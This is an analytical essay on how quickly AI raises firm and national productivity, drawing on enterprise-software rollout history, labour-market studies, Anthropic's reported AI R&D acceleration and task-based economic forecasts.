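A bottleneck could keep programmers' productivity gains from reaching customers. Suppose a team writes ten changes a week and its reviewers can check at most ten. If the programmers write thirteen with AI, the team still releases ten, and the backlog of unchecked changes grows by three every week. A study of the programmers would show a 30% gain, but customers would notice no difference. If the reviewers rushed to keep up, customers might notice more faults.

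### Firms

The clearest evidence that AI can hurt firms' performance comes from AI that predates chatbots. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to study factories' use of AI. They used surveys for 2017 and 2021 that covered tens of thousands of manufacturers, according to MIT Sloan. After adopting AI, firms initially became significantly less productive and less profitable, but on average they later grew faster than other firms.

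This resembles the productivity J-curve, but McElheran and colleagues found that unmeasured investment did not fully explain the early losses. Adopters had more half-finished goods in their factories, bought more robots and cut staff, all signs of costly changes to production. The later growth is an average for firms that got through the early losses, so a firm deciding whether to adopt AI should expect somewhat less growth. McElheran told MIT Sloan that established firms had particular trouble with the change.

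The broadest evidence on how generative AI affects firms still comes from surveys of managers. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026 (American Action Forum, *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*). Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

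The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, increase output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Producing 0.8% more with 0.7% fewer people would raise output per person by about 1.5%, close to their productivity forecast, so roughly half the expected gain would come from employing fewer people. Employees, however, expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

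The 1.4% average is far smaller than the 15% gain in customer support. But executives can misjudge both the past and future effects of AI. Few firms measure what their staff would have produced without AI, and a 1% improvement is easy to miss among a year's other changes.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) were somewhat more positive after surveying 734 American executives. An earlier version of their study, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, reported gains in labour productivity, with the largest in finance and highly skilled services. They also found a productivity paradox like those of earlier technologies, which they think is probably because the extra revenue arrives late. However, most firms had done little more than buy subscriptions, and the typical firm had added little equipment, which suggests that firms had made little of the complementary investment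 that a late payoff depends on.

### Jobs and pay

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish surveys about chatbots to official records of earnings and hours, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports that the surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations. The study therefore concerns the early years of chatbots, before most people had used agents.

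Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings and hours changed for people and workplaces that adopted chatbots and those that did not. After two years, they found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. The same was true of heavy users, people who reported large benefits, and workplaces that had invested a lot in AI. But employers did give staff new tasks, such as checking AI's output and connecting it to other systems. Some chatbot users moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to affect average pay.

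The Danish result is strong evidence about pay and hours but weaker evidence about productivity. If an accountant finishes more work in the same 37 hours for the same salary, the employer gains, but the pay and hours records do not change.

American data suggest that young people may already be losing opportunities. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups, ranked by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

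Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and older workers had no comparable gap.

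Employers were hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but did not seem to be dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI is used mainly to take over tasks rather than to help people do them. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and computer jobs, so a slump in the technology industry cannot fully explain it.

The result is less certain after accounting for education. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared only the most and least exposed occupations, the gap was about 18 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 11 to 25. After they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, it fell to 9 points, with a range from about 20 points lower to 1 point higher. Graduates may have had trouble finding work for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also affect graduates most because it is good at what people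 learn from books, in which case adjusting for education would hide part of its effect.

The two groups of occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Even if AI did cause it, employers may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, so the gap does not measure what AI does for them now.

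Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on early-career jobs in Denmark. This result and the American one may both be right, because the Danish records end earlier and the Danish study compared workplaces that adopted chatbots with ones that did not, while the American study compared occupations.

Call centres are an obvious place to look for job losses, given the gains in customer support. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) reports that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Only the last eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009 were lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then fell behind.

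If agents resolve 15% more issues per hour, a call centre can handle the same number with about 13% fewer hours of work. A 5.3% fall in employment is modest by comparison. Perhaps many centres still don't use AI well, or customers are asking for more help. Revelio Labs relies on the timing, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as companies cutting costs after the pandemic.

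The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This growth is compatible with a worldwide decline, because the industry also does work other than answering calls, and companies may still be moving work there from richer countries.

### National productivity

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that US businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised that to 2.4% in December. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

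The improvement since the 2010s is hard to attribute to AI, because about three of those seven years came before ChatGPT. The statistics also can't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Growth of 2.4% could include half a percentage point from AI, roughly what the executives in the four-country survey expect it to add each year, or it could come entirely from other causes.

An effect that small is also hard to distinguish from ordinary errors in the data. The December revision alone changed the annual figure by 0.3 points and raised the estimate of annualized growth for the quarter from 3.6% to 4.9%.

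Output per hour can rise even if nobody works any better. For example, the average goes up if firms hire fewer beginners, who usually produce less than experienced colleagues. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year while that of nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0%, but such comparisons help only a little in isolating AI's effect because industries differ in much more than their use of AI.

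### Why the gains shrink

Slow adoption explains much of why firms see little gain from AI. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and Gallup found that 16% of US employees use it every day. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and 16 of them use AI daily. If it helps with a third of their work and saves 15% of the time on that part, the firm saves 0.8% of its total hours. If the staff turn half of that time into useful output, the firm gains 0.4%, which is too small for most managers to notice.

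Slow adoption cannot explain why pay and hours did not change even among Denmark's heaviest users. How they used the time they saved matters more. Some of it probably went into new tasks that came with AI, such as checking its output. Some may have gone into better work or a less hurried day, which a record of hours would not show. The gap between speed and value in METR's survey and the bottleneck in software teams are other reasons that saving time may produce little.

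Because of poor measurement, the true gain from AI could be larger or smaller than estimated. Surveys of workers probably exaggerate it, while METR's second trial probably understated it because it missed the most enthusiastic users. National statistics may miss new skills and procedures that will bring benefits later. But measurement error cannot explain the losses at AI-using manufacturers, which had actual half-finished goods on hand, or the Danish results, because employers know what they pay people.

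Weak models may also be part of the reason. AI slowed the sixteen developers in METR's original study by 19%, but within about a year it apparently sped up the ten who returned by 18% on the same kind of work. The ranges are wide and the returning group is small, but these developers were already experts and used AI before, so better tools probably caused much of the change.

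## Is AI different enough from earlier software to break the comparison?

AI tools have improved faster than ERP buyers could expect their software to, so those buyers' experience may be a poor guide to AI.

A forecast for AI projects can change if it is based on something other than past enterprise software projects. Spreadsheets are office software too, but an employee could benefit from one within a week, without the employer changing anything. The consultants who ignored Lotus Notes as a place to share expertise eagerly took up email, so even within one office the right forecast depended on the kind of use. Factory electrification, which took a generation, would suggest a longer wait than ERP. If AI becomes able to do entire jobs, hiring might be a better precedent than any software.

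### Instructions in ordinary language

A company that buys ERP software has to turn its policies into thousands of settings before the software is useful. With an AI agent, the pump manufacturer's purchasing manager can write "buy castings for high-pressure pumps from South" and change the policy later by writing another sentence. This saves a lot of consultants' time and removes some misfits. For example, a model could have written the Singapore hospital's report by bed class, which no designer had planned for, as long as the bed class was somewhere in the data.

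However, settings also forced people to make decisions. Suppose the pump manufacturer tells an agent to give its best customers priority when stock is short. An ERP consultant would have asked what "best" means, because the system needs a definition. The agent can start at once on its own interpretation, perhaps that the best customers are the ones who buy the most. If the sales director meant the most profitable ones, the wrong customers will get their pumps first, and each shipment will look reasonable to anyone who checks it. A careful agent would ask, but then sales and finance may have to settle a disagreement they have avoided for years, and a better model cannot settle it for them.

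Being able to instruct AI in ordinary language doesn't help when nobody remembers to state a rule, such as the buyers' habit of avoiding one foundry's castings. An agent might find the rule in old emails, but models did worse in Epoch AI's tests when they had to infer a pattern from examples.

### Adoption without a project

Employers had to spend millions on an ERP system before anyone could use it. Claude Enterprise users who don't write code cost their employers under $75 a month on average (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). For an employee who costs $50 an hour, saving ninety minutes a month covers that. The employer can also cancel the subscription, so this kind of adoption should rarely produce the ruinous overruns found in large IT projects.

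In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Todd argues that prices probably understate AI's value because competition from open-source models holds them down. This makes sense for buyers who know what they are getting, but companies bought ERP systems partly because successful competitors had them, so buyers can also spend more than a technology is worth to them.

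Many people use AI, but only for a small share of their working hours. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates in a set of slides that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He estimates the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. At that rate, people would have to use AI for a fifth of their working hours to raise productivity by 5%. The share of hours has probably grown since then.

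Individual adoption also has a limit. A salesperson can draft a quotation with a chatbot without asking anyone, but can't let the chatbot change the factory's production plan. Spreadsheets are therefore the better comparison for drafting quotations, while ERP is still the better comparison for changing the production plan.

### AI that helps with its own rollout

An AI agent can attempt part of its own rollout, such as cleaning records and linking systems, which is probably the biggest difference between AI and an ERP package. Setup and customisation made up about 60% of the cost of a typical ERP installation, so halving that share would cut the cost of a $15 million project to $10.5 million.

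AI may speed up an installation less than it speeds up the technical work. Suppose 9 of the 21 months in an average installation went on technical work and the other 12 on decisions, training and trials with staff. An agent that did the technical work in a third of the time would bring the total down to 15 months. Even an agent that did it instantly could not bring the total below 12 months unless the other work also became faster.

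Independent evidence on how well agents do this work is indirect and comes mainly from tests by Artificial Analysis and METR, in which much of the agents' work fell short. Links between systems are a relatively favourable case for agents, because a programmer can check whether the lorry was booked.

Impressive demonstrations are weaker evidence that AI differs from earlier software. Google said its agents had built an operating system for $916. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses that claim to argue for independent evaluation. Writing a new program is also often easier than connecting to a twenty-year-old one with undocumented quirks. Estimates from consultancies need an outside check too, because consultancies sell the rollouts whose costs they estimate.

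Cleaning data is harder to check than linking systems. If an agent merges 500 pairs of customer records and gets 98% right, ten customers may receive somebody else's bills. Some errors aren't visible in the records. An agent can point out that the recorded stock of 150 pumps has not changed for six months, but a person has to go to the warehouse to find that there are only 120. A newer model could probably clean up invoice templates like those at the logistics company in *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, but experts would still have to check many of its results, because the experts there supplied knowledge that the company had not written down.

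### A product that improves during the rollout

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. A company could therefore have started a project as long as the average ERP installation with a model that usually failed at such a task and finished with one that usually succeeded. A pilot that fails at first may work several months later with hardly any changes.

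Models also get cheaper to use. Rijo reports that Anthropic says its model Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. The saving matters most when the model makes up a large part of a project's cost. If a company spends $1 million on an AI project and $100,000 of that goes to the model, a 40% cut saves $40,000, or 4% of the total.

Frequent upgrades also create extra work, because the company has to retest its workflow each time. Not every new version is an improvement in practice. Newer models usually score higher on benchmarks, but Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5.

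Rapid progress can even give companies a good reason to delay adopting AI. Suppose a system would cost a company $1 million to install today and save it $400,000 a year. If the company expects installation to cost only $500,000 next year, waiting means giving up $400,000 in savings but spending $500,000 less on installation, which leaves it $100,000 better off. It may face the same choice next year.

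### New firms

Companies founded after good AI models arrived can avoid much of the rollout problem. They have no old inventory software to connect and no accountants who want to keep an existing ledger. If they take customers from slower firms, the economy can change even though few established organisations do. Cisco's quick ERP project is a small precedent, since Cisco was a young company with few old rules.

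Replacing established firms takes time, though. If firms built around AI had 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, which would be exceptional growth, they would have 32% after five years and pass half in the sixth. Some organisations, such as Birmingham City Council, can't be replaced by new competitors at all. The threat of replacement may make established firms adopt AI sooner, but pressure can also make firms rush, as when Hershey installed its system too quickly for fear of missing a deadline.

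### AI developers as a test case

If organisations no longer hold software back, AI companies should be among the first places where this is visible. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic does not define a contribution in the filing, and it acknowledges there that no third party has verified several of its operating figures.

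Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that the estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models and includes work that people supervised. Even if the ratings are too generous, Anthropic has adopted AI much faster than any ERP buyer in the earlier studies adopted its new system.

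The amount of code produced is a poor measure of AI's benefit. Anthropic wrote that an eightfold rise in code output almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. According to a guess in a 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

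Tasks that AI doesn't speed up also limit the gain. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and half deciding what to build, reviewing results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding 45 times as fast and changes nothing else, the week's work takes about 51% of the time it used to (50% + 50%/45). The engineer is almost twice as fast overall, and even instant coding would only double the engineer's speed.

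The best outside evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the pace was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one, and it was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

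A doubling is still a large effect for one organisation, and it came within a few years of capable coding models becoming available. Anthropic is therefore a counterexample to the idea that organisations always take many years to benefit. However, METR measured the company's progress largely by its models' benchmark scores. These are a reasonable measure of output for a company that makes models, but they do not show that customers are getting twice as much value.

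Estimates also differ on how much individual productivity gains speed up a company's overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's claim that doubling overall progress would take productivity gains roughly ten times larger than those it had observed, or about fortyfold if the observed gain was fourfold. The post's own guess is that making everyone work five times as fast would be enough. On either view, a fourfold gain for each employee would less than double the company's rate of progress.

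The fourfold figure is doubtful. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought its staff survey was weak evidence because of the survey's sample size and framing, and because people find it hard to judge their own productivity.

Anthropic's revenue also grew quickly, rising about 45% in three months to about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's figures. That is more than the $16.3 billion it took in during the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). This is strong evidence that customers want AI, but the revenue is a cost to them. SAP also sold its package to most of the world's largest companies before researchers could find clear gains in those companies' profits.

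Nearly everything about an AI developer favours fast adoption. Its staff understand the models and can try new ones before customers do. Much of their work is code, which is already digital and can be tested by computer. The company is young, so it has few old systems. It also has an unusually strong motive, because the core of its business plan, as Mowshowitz reads the filing, is to have AI build its own successors, and it expects to lose to rivals if this fails. A hospital has hardly any of these advantages, so Anthropic's experience is better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

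The evidence also gives little reason to expect AI's gains to level off soon. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) describes Anthropic's view that a drastic acceleration is imminent.

### "Normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case that AI's effects will arrive slowly. It divides the path from research to impact into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, and people and firms decide whether to use them. Use then spreads through the economy as organisations and laws change. Each stage can only move so fast, so a better model speeds up only part of the process. Narayanan and Kapoor expect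 transformative economic effects to take decades, though they present this as their median outcome.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves, and that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

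Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast it has effects. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations. They were announcing a new research organisation devoted to such bottlenecks, so they have some stake in the bottlenecks mattering.

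The enterprise software record supports the view that organisations slow technology down, but it doesn't suggest that a single firm has to wait decades to benefit. Companies whose ERP projects succeeded typically saw benefits in two to three years. The estimate of decades comes from technologies such as factory electrification, which had to spread through an entire economy, including the firms that started late.

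### Replacing whole workers

Opponents think sufficiently capable AI would remove the bottleneck. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism and attribute it to many AI chief executives, some of whom predict a century of progress within a few years.

In a rollout, the argument goes, organisations change slowly because people have to learn new routines, agree on them and check one another's work. An AI system able to do a buyer's whole job could learn about the leaking castings by asking a colleague, as a new employee does, and could use the old stock program through the same screen as everyone else. The company would not have to redesign its processes to employ such a system, so we could learn little about it from a record of failed redesigns.

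This is a good objection to the ERP comparison, but hiring also takes time. A new buyer needs permission to spend money, someone to explain the job, and a manager who is responsible for their mistakes. A company can manage this when it replaces one of its twelve buyers, but if it replaces all twelve at once, nobody is left who knows about the castings. Canada's payroll project had this kind of problem when experienced staff left before the new system worked. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistakes. Even a perfect AI buyer would have to wait weeks for the foundry to cast the metal.

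The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Farrell and Shalizi (2026), argues that organisations would still need people even if AI had general human-level abilities. This seems right for the near future, since customers, courts and regulators want a person to hold responsible. It is less certain in the long run, because people can change the rules about who is held responsible.

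AI models don't yet meet the argument's condition, since none that Epoch AI tested met its standard for employees. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in open-ended tests. Both results may soon be outdated, given how quickly models have improved on other tests.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI has to be used in the world to improve. *Lab vs. Life* compares Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which researchers develop superintelligence in relative isolation in a laboratory. In the essay, progress needs feedback from real use, so slow adoption also slows the technology. Anthropic's results fit both accounts. The company improves its models quickly without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt them. But it is also one of the heaviest users of its own product and gets constant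 feedback on how well Claude writes code, though not the same feedback on how well Claude runs a hospital ward.

### Which causes of failure does AI remove?

The table shows how AI is likely to affect the main causes of failed rollouts. These are judgements, since few studies have tested them directly.

| Cause of failure | Likely effect of AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit between software and work | Weakens it | A model can handle cases that its designers did not plan for |
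| Faulty links to old systems | Weakens it | Agents can write and test links cheaply |
| Poor records | Weakens it in part | Agents can find contradictions but cannot count the stock |
| Unwritten rules | Could go either way | An agent may discover a rule, or break it hundreds of times before anyone notices |
| Bad news that does not reach the top | Leaves it alone | Managers still decide what to report |
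| Staff who lose by cooperating | Probably worsens it | People may be training a system that could take their jobs |
| Spending on a failing project | Probably worsens it | The next model always seems about to fix the problem |
| Cutting staff too early | Probably worsens it | Impressive demonstrations make the cuts look safe |

Incentives are the most serious problem in the lower half of the table. The divisional accountants in Markus's study resisted a system that merely let head office see their figures. An experienced buyer who explains every exception to an AI agent may be giving away the company's main reason to keep employing them. The company could promise to keep its buyers or pay them for their help, but either would reduce the saving that justified the project.

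AI could also make it harder to stop a bad project. A manager who wanted to continue an ERP project had to argue that little work remained, whereas the manager of an AI project can argue for waiting for the next model, because models have improved a lot in the past year. Waiting will sometimes be the right decision, which makes the bad projects harder to recognise.

AI mostly weakens the technical causes of failure, which accounted for much of the spending in an ERP project. It does not change, or makes worse, several of the human causes, including incentives, which have the best evidence. Enterprise software is therefore still the best reference class for AI that changes work shared between departments, although ERP's costs and delays are probably too high to use as starting estimates. It is a poor comparison for a person using a chatbot alone or a new company built around AI. It would also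 become a poor comparison for shared work if ordinary hospitals and councils, with staff who had no special interest in AI, began using agents to replace their payroll or finance systems in a few months.

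## How should forecasts of AI's economic impact use this record?

Economists usually forecast AI's economic impact from its abilities by multiplying a few estimates, such as the share of work AI can help with and the cost it saves on that work. Benchmarks help estimate those two, while the enterprise software record helps estimate how many firms will use AI, how much of the possible saving they will get, and when.

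### The task-based method

The best-known calculation, which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu circulated in 2024, is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). It starts from Hulten's theorem, which implies that if a task makes up 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1% more with the same workers and machines. Adding up the savings on every task gives the rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it.

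The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs to a productivity forecast. Tasks that AI could help with account for 20% of GDP. Using AI would be profitable in 23% of those, so it affects 4.6% of the economy. In the affected tasks, AI saves 27% of labour costs, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the value produced.

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Productivity therefore rises by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year, which nobody could detect in national statistics.

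Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

That is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's result. The difference comes from all three inputs. The first is three times Acemoglu's, the second about twice, and the third one and a half times.

Their case is strongest on the second input. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision that used the computing costs of the time, and Acemoglu in effect holds it fixed for a decade. If costs keep falling by 22% a year, AI becomes profitable in about half of the exposed tasks within ten years. Their other changes are more doubtful. The 60% is a share of tasks, which they assume is close to the share of GDP. Their 40% saving includes GitHub's trial with a simple web server, which Acemoglu left out because the task was too narrow.

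Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect from earlier technologies. AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if its effect matched that of electricity in 1920s Europe, or 0.8 if it matched that of the American computer boom of the late 1990s. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Aghion and Bunel assume the same delay for AI but count it from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, so they expect gains within a few years. Counting from ChatGPT's release instead would put the gains in the 2050s.

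### Newer estimates

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) accounts for improvements in models. In its experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, each year of progress in the best models cut the time for a task by 8%. Projecting this forward gives an average productivity gain of 175%, and multiplying by 19.9% of tasks and a labour share of 57% gives about 20% over ten years. This is probably much too high, because the calculation includes tasks where AI isn't profitable and uses the productivity gain as if it were a cost saving. A worker who gets 175% more done per hour cuts the labour cost of each task by 64%. Using that saving reduces the result to about 7%, and including only the 23% of those tasks where Acemoglu estimates AI is profitable reduces it to under 2%.

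*AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic's data on current AI use imply a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, started instead from investment in software and other intangibles. His central estimate is up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to a talk announcement by MS2Discovery.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats adoption as a separate input. It describes three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. The table uses the MIT Stone Center's comparison.

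| Estimate | Exposed tasks | Share of those where firms use AI | Saving | Labour share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.7% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in six years |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% in six years |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

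The savings in the last three rows are converted from logarithms, so multiplying across those rows gives less than the published gains, about a quarter less in the extreme scenario. GDP rises by more than TFP, because firms also add capital. It ends up 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells AI, but their modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. Some outside reviewers thought the extreme scenario was really a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

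### Adding adoption and realised benefit

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose AI can affect 20% of the economy's costs and save 25% of them. If every firm used it and got the full benefit, total costs would fall by 5%. Now suppose only 25% of firms have integrated AI into their work, and they get, on average, 40% of the possible benefit.

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.005

The saving is now 0.5%, a tenth as much, with the same models and benchmark scores. The 25% is close to the share of US businesses that use AI at all, so the share that have integrated it is probably lower today. The 40% is a guess, because the ERP studies did not measure what share of the planned benefit buyers received.

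| Change to the example | Total saving |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| AI affects 40% of costs | 1.0% |
| AI saves 50% of those costs | 1.0% |
| 75% of firms integrate it | 1.5% |
| 10% of firms integrate it | 0.2% |
| Firms realise 80% of the benefit | 1.0% |
| Firms realise 10% of the benefit | 0.1% |
| All four increases together | 12% |

Delay matters too. Suppose 5% of firms start each year until 25% have started, and each gets its full benefit after 31 months, the average time ERP projects took to show their first benefits. The last column uses half that wait because agents can do some of the setup themselves.

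| Years since the first firms started | No delay | 31 months | 15.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20% | 0% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 0.30% | 0.04% | 0.17% |
| 5 | 0.50% | 0.24% | 0.37% |
| 8 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

If AI's benefits arrived with the full ERP delay, a three-year forecast that ignored the delay would be about seven times too high, but an eight-year forecast would be correct. The enterprise record is therefore a reason to lower short-term forecasts much more than long-term ones. The estimates for the early years would be lower still if they subtracted what firms spend before the benefits arrive.

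A forecaster can't simply multiply a published estimate by 25% and 40%. Acemoglu's 23% already excludes unprofitable uses, and part of his 27% saving comes from a real customer support centre, where some of the benefit had already been lost. Korinek and colleagues already allow for slow adoption, so only the 40% could still apply. Applying it would cut their "substantial" scenario from 3.1% to about 1.2%, but would count the same losses twice if their savings are already what firms get in practice.

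### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The factors depend on one another. A better model saves more on each task, but it is also profitable for more tasks, and more firms adopt it. If it raised all four factors in the example by 20%, the total saving would roughly double, since 1.2^4 is about 2.1. One factor can also fall as another rises. Firms with the most to gain may adopt first, and then the average saving falls as AI spreads.

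Another weakness of the example is that it counts firms without weighting them by their costs. If the 25% of firms that integrate AI are large and account for half of the economy's costs, the saving is 1% rather than 0.5%.

Forecasters also can't work out the realised benefit from a failure rate. The 40% would be correct if 60% of projects achieved nothing and the rest met their targets, or if 90% achieved nothing and the other 10% gained four times what their owners had planned.

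Suppose 100 firms each spend $1 million on AI. If 95 get nothing and five gain $40 million each, the group spends $100 million and gains $200 million. If 60 succeed but gain only $1.5 million each, the group gets back only $90 million, even though far fewer firms fail. Nobody knows whether the gains from AI are this uneven. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found a fat tail in the costs of IT projects, but they did not measure benefits. Some of a firm's $40 million may also come from customers it took from competitors, which adds nothing to the economy.

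The calculation counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out wholly new products. If AI helps discover a drug for a previously untreatable disease, there is no old cost to reduce. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy while leaving out the most important ones, especially faster research. That objection is fair for a long forecast. For 2030 the omission may matter less, because Korinek and colleagues included research and found that it raised labour productivity by well under 1% even in the extreme scenario. Researchers in their model still have to wait for physical work, such as running experiments. Korinek and colleagues say this result is probably a lower bound, because they left out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

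Very high forecasts need to account for the limited savings from automating any one task. If AI made the pump manufacturer's quotations free, and quotations were 1% of its costs, the firm would save 1%, and any further savings would have to come from other work. Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that double-digit growth would require, among other things, fast automation across the whole economy and continued high spending on whatever AI automates. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, yet consider economic growth of 4% to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. That would still be enormous, since an economy growing by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years.

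### What forecasters expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey, which closed in February 2026. The economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but their median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year, barely above the recent 2.4%.

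They were also asked to assume rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists, assuming rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| AI specialists, assuming rapid progress | 3.7% | 5.3% |

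The economists predicted that TFP would grow 1.2% a year by 2030, up from 1.0% in 2025. If AI caused the whole increase, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, more than Acemoglu's estimate and less than Aghion and Bunel's. The economists predicted 2.0% growth if AI progress is rapid.

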